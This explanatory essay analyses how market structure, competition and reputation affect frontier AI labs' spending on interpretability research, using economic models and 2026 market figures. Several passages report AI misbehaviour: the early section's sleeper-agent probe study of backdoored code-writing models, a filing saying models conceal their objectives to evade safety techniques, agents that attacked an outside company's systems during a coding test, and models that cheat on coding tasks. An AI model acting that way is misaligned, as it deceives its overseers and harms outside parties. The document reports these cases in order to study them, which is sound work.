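# How market competition shapes whether frontier labs invest in interpretability

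## Interpretability, the labs that fund it, and what competition means

Interpretability is research that explains an AI model's behaviour by examining its internal computations, not only its outputs. These models are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers, which a company sets by training on text, images and code. Nobody programs the individual behaviours, so even the company that trained a model often cannot explain a particular answer. A few companies build the most capable models, and each decides how much computing power ("compute") and how many researchers to devote to interpretability. These companies compete for customers, staff and technical advantage. Whether that rivalry leads them to invest more or less in interpretability depends partly on what one means by competition.

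### What the research does

As a model processes text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that detects one fact from those numbers. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested probes on models that the company had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared in the prompt. One model wrote code with hidden security holes when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The researchers built a probe from the difference between activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. The probe almost perfectly distinguished the cases where the model was about to misbehave from the rest. But the researchers had trained the models to misbehave, and bad behaviour that arises by accident may be harder to detect.

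A probe finds only what researchers chose to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns a very large dictionary of "features", many of which match a human concept. It is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few of these features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Adly Templeton and colleagues trained several on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. One feature was active when the Golden Gate Bridge was mentioned in several languages or shown in pictures. When the researchers forced it to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge, which is good evidence that the feature affects behaviour and isn't merely correlated with it.

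Circuit analysis traces how features act on one another between prompt and answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found features for Texas active between "Dallas" and "Austin", and when they swapped in features for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. The method gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by over 100 experts, cautions that interpretability techniques need major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly.

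Oversight tools are all the methods for checking, auditing or monitoring a model, whether or not they use interpretability. A probe that runs on live traffic is both an oversight tool and a use of interpretability, while reading the reasoning a model writes out before its answer is only an oversight tool. The overlap has grown at Anthropic, where the interpretability team long aimed to explain fully how models work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the team's shift towards work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring activations and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason for the shift is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading that text reveals fewer problems.

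### What it costs a lab

The compute needed for interpretability varies greatly by method. A probe needs little, while sparse autoencoders can need a lot. For *Gemma Scope* (2024), Tom Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind used more than a fifth of the compute that had trained GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, and stored about 20 million gigabytes of activations. By comparison, Anthropic estimated that all its safety work used about 6% of its research compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

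Staff are costly too. Anthropic spends over $100,000 per employee per month (Hale, 2026, *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*). That is a company-wide average, but at that rate a team of fifty would cost at least $60 million a year. This is small compared with Anthropic's revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Researchers' time is probably scarcer than money, since many of them could be improving the next model instead.

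The cost of delay is the hardest to estimate. A lab that holds back a new model loses the extra sales it would have brought, plus any customers who leave for a rival in the meantime. The old model keeps selling, so the loss is not the lab's full daily revenue, which is about $180 million at $16.8 billion a quarter. Labs do sometimes slow down. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, report that OpenAI slowed its most advanced training after its agents attacked an outside company's systems during a coding test. That slowdown was meant to strengthen security, so it doesn't show how much interpretability costs.

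### Who the labs are, and how concentrated the market is

A frontier lab is a company that develops models at or near the highest current level of capability. In late 2026, frontier labs include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026) describes Muse Wonder as Meta's first frontier model. According to VandeHei and Allen, every frontier lab has a team working out what its own AI is doing.

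Economists usually summarise how a market divides among firms with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). Write each firm's share of the market as a fraction *s*, square the shares and add them:

HHI = 10,000 × (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²)

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a monopoly scores 10,000 and a market of four equal-sized firms scores 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. United States agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

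The market looks fragmented when measured by usage. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated a concentration index of 1,149 using data for 20 July 2026 from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many suppliers' models. The largest supplier had 19% and no other reached 16%. The index is a lower bound because Akimitsu left the smallest suppliers' squared shares out of the sum.

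The market looks very different when measured by revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic took about 89% of the roughly $80 billion in annualised revenue of 34 leading AI startups, according to MT Newswires' *Market Chatter* (2026), which cites The Information. MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue* puts Anthropic's share at about half of the total. Shares of 50% for Anthropic and 39% for OpenAI give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 4,000.

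However, that sample leaves out Google and Meta. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts annualised revenue in August at $65 billion for Anthropic and over $40 billion for OpenAI, in a generative AI market approaching $200 billion. In that wider market, the two firms contribute only about 1,460 points, and the total depends on how other firms split the remaining half.

| What is measured | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms | Basis |
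|---|---|---|---|
| Usage on OpenRouter, July 2026 | 1,149 | 8.7 | Akimitsu |
| Frontier models released, by developer, 2025 | about 490 | about 20 | Akimitsu |
| Revenue of 34 AI startups, May 2026 | about 4,000 | 2.5 | Calculated from MT Newswires and MediaPost |
| Revenue of all generative AI, August 2026 | at least 1,460 | at most 7 | Calculated from You and Bye |

Price explains part of the difference. If two suppliers handle equal usage but one charges nine times as much, the index is 5,000 by usage and 8,200 by revenue. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, accounted for about 66% of activity on OpenRouter, and such models tend to be cheap. The customers also differ. PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Get 80% of Revenue From 1% of Customers* reports that the top 1% of customers bring in 80% of enterprise revenue at both labs, and a single routing platform is a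 poor guide to what those customers buy. The revenue figures have flaws too. The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion* notes that both labs pass part of their revenue on to the large technology companies that back them. The sample also includes firms such as Cursor, a coding tool that pays Anthropic for its models, so the total counts some money twice.

Revenue is probably the better guide to what a lab will spend on research, because it pays for the research. Neither measure shows how hard the firms compete.

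### What "more competition" can mean

One meaning of competition is fragmentation, the division of an industry among more firms. Each firm then has fewer sales over which to spread the fixed cost of a research team. Each also bears less of the damage when an accident discredits the whole industry.

Another is closer substitutes, meaning products so alike that customers lose little by switching. Patience argues that open-weight models limit what the labs can charge even without winning much of the market. Thin margins leave less money for research that pays off slowly. They also make anything that sets a product apart more valuable, which strengthens quality competition, in which firms win customers by offering a better product at a given price.

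Competition can also intensify because the follower catches up. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives OpenAI and Anthropic the same model score in November 2026, and annualised revenue of about $70 billion and $81 billion respectively. A lab with a year's lead can spend a month on a puzzling result and still release first, which a lab with no lead cannot do. Customers notice when a lab falls behind. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to a period when its models compared poorly with rivals'.

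Finally, the reward for being first can grow. A race here means rivalry in which much of the reward goes to whoever reaches a capability level first. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026, the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. If AI improving AI can make a small lead compound, a firm loses more by delaying, however many competitors it has.

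These quantities do not necessarily change together. A merger of two trailing labs would reduce the number of firms but might narrow the gap to the leader. A study that finds "competition" bad for safety may have varied only one of these quantities, and its result may not apply to the others.

### Private and social return

The private return on a piece of research is its value to the lab that pays for it. The social return is its value to everyone, including customers, rivals and bystanders. The two differ as follows:

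social return = private return + gains to others − profits taken from rivals

A lab that looks only to profit will refuse a project that costs $10 million, earns it $8 million and spares outsiders $20 million of harm, although the project is worth $28 million in all. The same lab will fund a $10 million project that earns it $12 million, even if $9 million of that is profit from customers who leave rivals and are no better served, so that society gains only $3 million. Economists call this shift of profit from rivals business stealing, and because of it competition can in principle produce too much of some research as well as too little.

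Bengio and colleagues argue that companies invest too little in preventing harm from AI. Many of these harms fall on third parties and are often diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, so companies have less reason to pay for preventing them. For example, someone whose likeness appears in a fake intimate image suffers a harm that the developer does not. The hazard externality is the part of the danger that falls on others and that the lab therefore ignores. Competition adds to the problem because a lab that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one. Unclear legal liability also gives labs less reason to be careful.

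A monopolist would also ignore harm to bystanders, so the externality alone does not show that competition makes things worse. That claim depends on what a lab loses by delaying. The argument is also about risk reduction in general, and the report discusses interpretability elsewhere, as a gap in scientific understanding.

Not all labs answer only to profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. This duty makes the company consider some of the social benefit of research, but it doesn't set how much research the company must do. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the same filing has little about risks to everyone else.

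### How interpretability differs from other safety work

Formal models of AI races usually treat "safety effort" as a single quantity that slows a lab down and makes its product less dangerous. Interpretability fits this description poorly for four reasons.

Interpretability research can turn up unwelcome facts. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Anthropic also said that its ability to measure alignment (how well a model keeps to its intended goals) "may decline as a result". A lab that finds such a problem must fix it, disclose it or knowingly release the model with it. Each option has drawbacks, which gives labs a reason not to look. However, a fault is usually cheaper if the lab finds it before it shows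 up at a customer such as a bank.

A company choosing a model can test its speed and the code it writes, but cannot easily tell whether the developer's interpretability research describes the model's internals correctly. Economists use the term hidden quality for a property that buyers cannot judge before purchase and sometimes cannot judge afterwards. Unless someone trustworthy checks the research, hidden quality weakens the reward for careful work and may raise the reward for work that only looks impressive.

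Rivals can copy a lab's interpretability findings and adopt its published methods at little cost, and DeepMind has given its tools away. This is a spillover, a benefit that other firms receive without paying for it. Spillovers lower appropriability, the share of an investment's value that the investing firm can keep, so a lab may prefer to wait for others' results. But a lab still needs people who understand a method in order to copy it, which is a reason to keep a team. A lab may also gain when rivals adopt its safety methods, because an accident at one lab can hurt the whole industry.

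Interpretability can also improve the product. Researchers who find out why a model ignores instructions or cheats on a task may be able to correct the cause, and customers will notice the improvement even if they don't know how it was made. Competition on quality should therefore increase investment in interpretability, especially in methods that fix faults customers can see, and much less in a full account of how a model works.

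## Interpretability as a product feature that customers pay for

A lab will fund some interpretability research because customers pay for the results, such as a model that makes fewer mistakes or one whose decisions a bank can defend. Economists have long studied how rivals affect what a firm spends on improving its product, but most of their results concern quality in general. Two of the economic models below deal with AI, but one is about explaining single decisions to customers and the other is about safety training, so neither covers interpretability in the strict sense.

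### How much a lab would spend

Suppose a lab charges a price *p*, pays *c* in computing costs for each unit it sells, and spends a fixed amount *I* on interpretability. The quantity it sells, *Q*, falls as the price rises and grows with *I*. Its profit is

profit = (*p* − *c*) × *Q* − *I*

The lab should add to *I* until the last dollar brings in exactly one dollar of extra margin:

(*p* − *c*) × (extra units sold per extra dollar of *I*) = 1

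It should also raise its price until the gain from customers who stay equals the loss from customers who leave. At that price,

(*p* − *c*) / *p* = 1 / ε

Here ε is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. Let η be the percentage by which sales grow when *I* rises by 1%. Multiplying the condition for *I* by *I* / (*p* × *Q*) and substituting 1/ε for the margin gives

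*I* / (*p* × *Q*) = η / ε

The share of revenue that goes to interpretability therefore equals the elasticity of demand with respect to interpretability divided by the price elasticity. This rule takes its name from Dorfman and Steiner's *Optimal Advertising and Optimal Quality* (1954). *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (Bagwell, 2003) places it in the theory of monopoly advertising, but the derivation works for any fixed spending that attracts buyers.

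Competition tends to raise both elasticities. A customer who can easily switch is quicker to leave over a price increase and also quicker to come over for a better product. The share of revenue rises only if η grows by a larger proportion than ε. The following numbers are purely illustrative:

| | η | ε | Margin | Share of revenue spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak rivalry | 0.02 | 2 | 50% | 1% |
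| Strong rivalry, customers respond sharply to quality | 0.06 | 4 | 25% | 1.5% |
| Strong rivalry, customers respond mainly to price | 0.03 | 4 | 25% | 0.75% |

Strong rivalry halves the margin, so each extra sale is worth half as much. The lab spends a larger share only when interpretability brings in more than twice as many extra sales as before.

A lab can spend a larger share of its revenue on interpretability and still spend less money. If it raised that share from 1% to 1.5% but lost half its revenue to new rivals, its interpretability spending would fall by a quarter.

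The rule holds rivals' choices fixed, which matters when all the labs are improving at once. If they all make the same improvement, few customers switch, and the labs have spent money only to keep the customers they had. But any lab that stopped would lose customers to the others.

### Which customers count

There is another way to write the rule that makes the effect of competition easier to see. Call a customer marginal if a small price increase would make them leave. Let *v* be the extra amount that the marginal customer would pay because of one more dollar of interpretability. The lab can raise its price by *v* without losing that customer, and it collects the increase from everyone it serves. So it keeps investing until

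*v* × *Q* = 1

The ease of switching does not affect investment here, because two effects cancel exactly. When customers switch more readily, an improvement wins more sales, but thinner margins make each sale worth less. Investment then depends on the number of units sold and how much the marginal customer cares about interpretability. Fragmentation leaves each lab with fewer sales, so it reduces investment unless it also changes who the marginal customer is. In the table, the two cases of strong rivalry have the same price and budget and differ only in *v*, which is twice as high in the first.

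A lab's marginal customer may value quality differently from its average customer. Michael Spence showed in a 1975 article in *The Bell Journal of Economics* that a monopolist that charges everyone the same price sets quality by what the marginal buyer would pay for it, whereas the benefit to society depends on the average buyer. Suppose a lab has 1,000 customers of equal size and could make its model more reliable for $20 million. The marginal customer would pay $10,000 more for the improved model, and the average customer $30,000 more. The lab can raise its price by only about $10,000, which brings in about $10 million, so it turns the project down even though its customers value it at $30 million. If the marginal customer valued reliability more than the average one, the lab could spend too much.

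A regulator cannot tell from prices what the other customers would pay, so to correct the error it would have to find out the average valuation some other way.

*A Price Theory of Multi-Sided Platforms* (Weyl, 2009) gives an example of each error. Loyal American Express cardholders care more than marginal ones about how many shops accept the card, so the company does too little to recruit shops. Loyal readers of the *New York Times* dislike advertising more than marginal readers do, so the newspaper may carry too much of it. Weyl offers these as illustrations, without supporting data.

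A frontier lab would invest much more in interpretability if its marginal customer were a hospital that will not adopt AI until it can check how the model reaches its answers than if it were a programmer who wants the cheapest model that works. Competition probably changes who the marginal customer is. A monopolist's marginal customers are deciding whether to use AI at all, while a lab with close rivals must also worry about experienced, heavy users who could switch. If those users have had trouble with unreliable models, competition raises the value that the marginal customer places on interpretability.

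Spence's problem is also smaller where labs negotiate with individual buyers. OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their enterprise revenue from a few very large customers. A lab can ask these customers what they want and charge each of them for it, so it has a reason to meet their preferences even when they wouldn't leave otherwise.

### Why rivals may not match each other's quality

So far we have assumed that each lab takes its rivals' behaviour as given. In practice a lab knows that its research will affect the prices its rivals charge later. In Avner Shaked and John Sutton's 1982 model, firms choose the quality of their products and then compete on price. If two firms choose the same quality, buyers take the cheaper product, and the price falls to cost. The firms earn more by choosing different qualities, so that one serves buyers who will pay for the best and the other those who want a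 low price.

*Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2022) models a strong case of this effect. Two firms sell AI products to buyers who differ in how much they value quality. The better firm serves two-thirds of the buyers at twice its rival's price. The rival chooses the lowest possible quality, even though the first small improvement would cost almost nothing, because narrowing the quality gap would set off a price war that hurts it more than the extra quality helps.

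One lab could make interpretability its selling point while another keeps its prices low and does little interpretability work. Having a second lab in the market would then not mean having a second serious interpretability programme. This depends on buyers being able to see the difference between the labs' interpretability work, which is doubtful.

Competition might also lower even the best quality on sale. In older work such as *Monopoly and Product Quality* (Mussa and Rosen, 1978), a monopolist almost always sells lower quality than competing firms would, but that model assumes every unit of a better product costs more to make. Interpretability research is closer to writing software, because the lab pays once and can use the result in every copy.

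*Screening in digital monopolies* (Dall'Ara and Sartori, 2026) studies goods of this kind. Each firm pays to develop a product of some quality and can then make copies or cut-down versions at no further cost. A monopolist sets its top quality below what would be best for society, because it can't charge each customer the full value of an improvement. Competition makes this worse. Two firms that can both supply a given quality drive its price to zero, so the leader earns money only on the part of its quality that exceeds the runner-up's. Every firm must pay for development before it knows whether it will lead.

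The mathematics is simple at this point. Let *V′* be the extra revenue that a monopolist would get from a little more quality and *c′* the extra cost of developing it. With *n* active firms, each firm gets that revenue only if all the others end up with lower quality. If *H* is the probability that any one rival does, the firm is willing to invest up to the point where

*V′* × *H*^(*n* − 1) = *c′*

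The firms randomise their investment so that this holds at every quality they might choose. With two or more active firms, the best quality on sale is always below the monopolist's. Many buyers at the bottom of the market may gain, since they get the runner-up's quality for free. Two firms can be better or worse for society than one, and each active firm after the second makes society worse off.

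Frontier models do not fit all of these assumptions. A lab pays for computing each time a customer uses its model, and models with similar scores, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, still sell for well above zero. The assumption about what customers know also matters. In a 2019 model by Garrett, Gomes and Maestri, where buyers do not all see the same offers, more competition raises the quality they receive. Dall'Ara and Sartori's result is probably most relevant to an improvement that every leading lab is likely to make, because none could then charge extra for it.

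### When explaining more means charging less

Mohammadi and colleagues then add explanations to their model. An explanation here is a reason a firm gives a customer for one decision, such as which parts of a loan application led to a rejection. Firms can produce these with free software that estimates how much each input contributed to an output. This is very different from studying an AI model's internal computations, but firms could compete over both in the same way.

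Each of the two firms sells one product and chooses three things: how much to explain, how good to make the product, and what to charge. Quality costs money, with the cost rising as the square of quality. Explaining costs nothing. Every customer buys from one of the firms, and gets

benefit = value of quality − price − *t* × (1 − ξ) × *d*

The explanation level ξ runs from 0, for no explanation, to 1, for a full one. The number *d* measures how poorly a firm's style of explanation fits the customer, and *t* is how much customers mind a bad fit. For example, one applicant may want to know which facts counted against them, while another wants to know what to change before applying again. A full explanation (ξ = 1) suits everyone, so *d* no longer matters.

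Since explanations are free and customers like them, one might expect both firms to explain everything. They don't. When the firms use different styles and customers choose mainly by explanation, both settle on

ξ = 1 − 1 / (36 × β × *t*)

where β sets how expensive quality is. If β × *t* is 0.1, the firms explain 72% of what they could, and if it is 0.5 they explain 94%. The level never reaches 100%.

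The firms limit how much they explain because their different styles keep customers from treating them as interchangeable. As both explain more, the difference shrinks and they have to compete harder on price. Rearranging the formula gives *t* × (1 − ξ) = 1 / (36 × β), which does not depend on *t*. So when customers care more about explanations, the firms explain more, but only enough to keep the penalty for a bad fit the same, which preserves the difference they need to support their prices.

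A legal requirement can backfire for the same reason. If a regulator makes both firms explain everything, their products may become so similar that neither can recover what it spent on quality. Both then leave the market, and customers have nothing to buy. When the firms use the same style of explanation, too strict a requirement can leave the model with no stable outcome. Mohammadi and colleagues count that case as making everyone worse off, which seems too strong, since a model without a stable outcome doesn't predict what customers would get.

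The case against regulation is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Mohammadi and colleagues find that a requirement set at the right level generally leaves society better off or no worse off, and that only an excessive one does harm. Real AI firms also differ in many ways besides how they explain decisions, so losing this difference would seldom drive them out of business.

Another result is that when customers choose mainly by explanation and firms can choose whether to meet a standard, only the higher-quality firm ever gains from offering explanations when no other firm does. A firm with a worse product cannot make up for it by explaining it better. If the same is true of interpretability, labs that fall behind on capability will not try to catch up by making their models easier to understand.

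The model leaves out the main obstacle for a frontier lab, which is that interpretability is expensive and may not work. The model does show that a firm might hold back from investing for reasons other than cost.

### Safety work in an AI supply chain

Many people use frontier models through another company's product. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines who pays for safety in that case. In its setup, one lab supplies a model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a customer service chatbot. The chatbot lowers an agency's costs but sometimes causes accidents, such as giving a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. The agency bears the cost of these accidents, and more safety training makes them rarer. In the paper, "safety investment" means gathering data for that training, so the results are about safety work in general.

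Events happen in this order:

1. The lab decides how much safety data to gather.
2. Each firm bargains with the lab over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The firms decide how much to sell, and prices adjust until customers buy it all.

A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

cost = *a* + *b* / *K*^β

where *K* is the effective amount of safety data, *b* is the part of accident costs that more data can reduce, and β (unrelated to the β in the previous model) is how quickly it does so. The firm's own data counts in full. The lab's data is less relevant to any particular business, so *n* examples from the lab count as only *n*^ρ, with ρ between 0 and 1. If ρ is one half, 10,000 examples from the lab are worth 100 of the firm's own.

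Let λ be the price of one example and *A* the profit a firm loses when its unit cost rises by one. The firm wants to minimise *A* × *b* / *K*^β + λ × *K*, which it does by aiming for

*K* = (β × *b* × *A* / λ)^(1 / (1 + β))

Competition enters through *A*. A firm that cuts its accident costs can sell more, partly by taking customers from rivals. Taking those customers raises the firm's profit but not the industry's total, so each firm aims for more safety than would maximise that total.

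Tsoy's formulas also show that each firm aims for less safety when there are more firms. The figures below are for an illustrative case in which the firms' products are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β is 1. They are scaled so that each firm's target is 100 when there are two firms.

| Number of firms | What each firm aims for | What would maximise industry profit | What would maximise market welfare |
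|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87 | 115 |
| 5 | 83 | 54 | 86 |

In this example, going from two firms to five lowers the actual level of safety, because each firm sells and earns less and so has less reason to invest. Yet each firm exceeds the industry's preferred level by more, 53% instead of 15%, so a finding that competition pushes investment "above the optimum" does not mean that more competitors make products safer. Making the products more alike lowers investment when they start out very different and raises it when they are already similar.

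The last column adds customers' gains to the industry's profit. In both rows, the firms invest less than this total would justify. With five firms, they would invest more than it justifies if their products were slightly more alike, above about 0.59 on the same scale. Tsoy's measure of market welfare omits the direct harm that accidents do to customers, so the socially optimal investment may well be higher than the column suggests.

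The lab pays for its safety data before it negotiates, then shares the benefit with its customer firms through the fee. The firms know the money is already spent and have no reason to repay all of it, which economists call a hold-up problem. Suppose the two sides split the benefit equally, the firms pay a flat subscription, ρ is one half, and the firms are still adding data of their own. By Tsoy's formulas, the lab then gathers only a quarter of the data that would maximise industry profit. The firms would gladly pay for more if they could agree on it together, but they bargain separately. Charging by the token (the small unit of text labs use to measure usage) makes the lab invest even less, because this raises the firms' costs with every sale and leaves less profit to share.

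More investment by the lab doesn't always make the final product safer. Each firm has a target for *K*, and if the lab supplies more of it, the firm supplies less. The accident rate starts to fall only when the lab's data alone exceeds the firms' target. That can happen when a lab has many customers, because the same safety data serves them all. A lab's interpretability research can also serve many customers at once. Customers of a closed model can't do this research themselves because they have no access to its activations, so they have none to cut back when the lab does more, although they might cut back on testing.

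Tsoy's main model has only one lab, and the competition is among its customers, so it does not directly address rivalry between labs. An appendix sketches a version with several labs, in which each firm is matched with a lab at the outset and can threaten to switch when it bargains over the fee. Tsoy concludes that fees fall and investment stays the same. Open-weight models have the same effect when firms use them only as a threat. Firms that adopt them lose the benefit of the lab's safety work, and the total level of safety is generally lower.

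The conclusion about several labs is hard to accept as it stands. In the sketch, firms choose a lab before the lab chooses its safety investment, so no lab can win customers by being safer. That removes the mechanism that made the downstream firms invest so much. The sketch also doesn't cover the effect of dividing customers among the labs. In the main model, a lab's return on safety grows with the number of firms it serves, so a lab with a third of the customers should invest less. A full model of competing labs would need to include both competition for customers, which should raise safety investment, and the division of customers, which should lower it.

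Tsoy also limits the analysis to everyday errors that become predictably rarer with more data, and excludes catastrophic risks. A travel agency notices when its chatbot gives bad advice, but it has no way to tell that a model is concealing its objectives, and most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on others. The paper then compares ways of regulating the lab and its customers.

### Do customers want interpretability?

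All of this assumes that interpretability increases sales. The clearest demand for explanations comes from industries where the law requires them. Mohammadi and colleagues describe how American credit law makes lenders tell rejected loan applicants the main reasons for the decision. This has led the credit bureaus Experian and Equifax to work on AI models that produce these reasons.

It's less clear that this demand reaches frontier labs. A refused loan applicant needs to know, for example, that their income was too low, and a list of features active inside a language model would not help. A bank that has to explain its decisions may also just use a simple model that anyone can read. Mohammadi and colleagues cite work by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who found that such models are often about as accurate as complex ones on data with meaningful categories, such as income and credit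 history. Frontier models are more useful for reading documents or writing code, where the law seldom requires an explanation.

Market forecasts don't separate research on the internals of frontier models from the much broader category of explainable AI. Mohammadi and colleagues quote a consultancy that valued the explainable AI market at $4.4 billion in 2021 and expected it to reach $21 billion by 2030, but a forecast is not evidence of sales.

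Debugging is a stronger commercial reason for interpretability, because buyers will pay to avoid dangerous errors that testing misses. In the mid-1990s, researchers trained a neural network to decide which pneumonia patients a hospital should admit. The network rated patients with asthma as lower risk because, in the records it had learned from, hospitals had sent those patients straight to intensive care, where most survived. Using the network to decide admissions could have killed people. A test on similar records would have missed the mistake, because the network's predictions matched them. Finding it required examining what the network had learned.

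Peter Norvig, a former research director at Google, has argued that people are bad at explaining their own decisions too, and that watching an AI system's outputs over time is a better way to judge it than looking inside. A customer who agrees will pay for a good track record, and interpretability then competes with every other way of producing one.

In the Dorfman-Steiner rule, the elasticity η is how much sales respond to reliability multiplied by how much reliability responds to spending on interpretability. Suppose sales grow by 0.5% when errors fall by 1%, and errors fall by 0.02% when the lab spends 1% more on interpretability. Then η is 0.01. With a price elasticity of 4, the rule implies that the lab should spend 0.25% of its revenue on interpretability. For a lab with Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, that is about $170 million a year. These elasticities are invented,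 but even small ones justify a large budget when revenue is this high. A team of fifty at $60 million a year would pay for itself if spending 10% more on it raised sales by just under 0.04%.

No lab could measure such a small effect of interpretability on sales, because a frontier lab's sales change by far more whenever a rival releases a model. Managers therefore have to rely on judgement, and those who doubt that interpretability helps will never see sales figures that prove them wrong.

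Companies that sell interpretability tools, such as the startup Goodfire, offer a more direct test of demand, because their customers pay for the tools separately. Steady revenue from repeat customers would be much stronger evidence than money from investors, which reflects hopes about future sales. But even good sales would not show that frontier labs' customers would pay for interpretability. Using such tools requires access to a model's internals, so the buyers are likely to be companies that train their own models or adapt open-weight ones.

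AI safety researchers argue on online forums about whether interpretability pays commercially. Those who think it does argue that it helps labs debug and control their models. They say that a lab that understands why its model cheats on a coding task can fix the cause, and that the first lab to do so will win customers. Sceptics can reply that labs usually fix such faults by adding training examples and testing again, without learning what went wrong inside the model. The disagreement matters to donors and governments as well as labs, because interpretability work that pays for itself doesn't need donations or public funding.

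A lab could resolve much of the dispute by giving one team interpretability tools and another team the same budget for ordinary testing and retraining, then comparing how many of the same faults each team fixes without creating new ones. If the team with interpretability tools fixed more, competition for customers would give every lab a reason to fund that kind of work.

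## Reputation, recruitment and claims that buyers cannot check

Customers can't see whether a lab followed up a worrying result from its interpretability team before releasing a model. When quality is hidden like this, a firm can promise careful work, charge for it and then skip it. The main restraint is the fear of losing future sales if customers find out.

### When reputation keeps a firm honest

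Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when that fear is strong enough. Suppose cutting corners saves a lab *s* a year, and exposure would cost it a yearly profit of *m* for good. At an interest rate of *r*, that lost stream of profit is worth *m* / *r* today. If customers always find out within a year, the lab stays honest when

*m* / *r* > *s*

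Customers may take much longer, or never find out. Let *d* be the chance of exposure in any one year. Each year of cutting corners then brings in *s* and carries a chance *d* of losing *m* / *r*, so the condition becomes

*d* × *m* / *r* > *s*

The table shows how much yearly profit must be at stake when *r* is 20%. The smaller saving is the cost of the fifty-person team from the first section. The larger is an invented figure for a lab that also skips long investigations that would delay its releases.

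| Saved each year by cutting corners | Chance of exposure each year | Yearly profit that must be at stake |
|---|---|---|
| $60 million | 100% | $12 million |
| $60 million | 5% | $240 million |
| $1 billion | 100% | $200 million |
| $1 billion | 5% | $4 billion |

Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $67 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so $240 million is a small amount for it to have at stake. Reputation could plausibly protect an interpretability team's budget, but it is much less likely to make a lab delay a profitable model because of something the team found.

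Competition that erodes margins weakens the mechanism. In the last row, a lab with $6 billion a year at stake stays honest. If rivals force prices down and halve that profit to $3 billion, cutting corners becomes more profitable than staying honest. In a perfectly competitive market, where price equals cost, no firm has any profit to lose, so none has a reason to keep its word.

Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, derived the price that a good product needs:

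price = *c*(*q*) + *r* × (*c*(*q*) − *c*(*q*₀))

Here *c*(*q*) is the cost of making a unit of quality *q*, *q*₀ is the worst quality a firm could get away with selling, and *r* is the interest rate over the time buyers take to notice poor quality. If a good unit costs $10 to make, the worst costs $6 and *r* is 20%, the price must be at least $10.80. A legal minimum that raised the cost of the worst unit to $8 would lower that minimum price to $10.40, because cheating would save less. A lab pays for interpretability once, not on every unit, but the same logic applies.

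The price premium that a trusted firm earns can survive the arrival of new firms, because a newcomer has to sell good quality at a loss until buyers trust it, and the premium it earns later only repays that loss. Klein and Leffler add that firms may spend heavily on things that become worthless if customers leave, such as advertising, and that buyers can take this spending as a sign that the firm means to stay honest. A famous interpretability group could reassure a lab's buyers in the same way.

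Reputation rewards good work only after a delay. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, showed that this delay leads firms that set their quality permanently to choose a lower level than they would if buyers could see it. Frontier labs replace their models within months, so customers may stop using a model before they learn how carefully the lab examined it.

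### Customers need somewhere to go

The number of customers who would leave, which we have so far treated as fixed, depends on competition. A monopolist's customers have no other supplier, so their threat to leave is weak. Johannes Hörner's *Reputation and Competition* (2002) models markets in which competition keeps firms working hard because disappointed customers can switch to a rival with a better record.

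When a lab is exposed for making a false claim, the profit it loses equals its margin multiplied by the revenue it loses. Suppose a monopolist has a margin of 60% and would lose 5% of its revenue. Exposure then costs it 3% of its revenue each year. With one or two close rivals, the margin might be 30% and the loss of revenue 40%, which makes the penalty 12%. If many near-identical suppliers drove the margin down to 4%, the penalty would be only 2% even if the lab lost half its revenue. On these invented numbers, a lab has the strongest incentive to avoid false claims when it has a few strong rivals.

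Switching labs also has to be worth the trouble for customers. They gain nothing by switching if every lab neglects the same work, and they may not know which lab to choose if nobody can tell which ones are careful.

### Evidence from other industries

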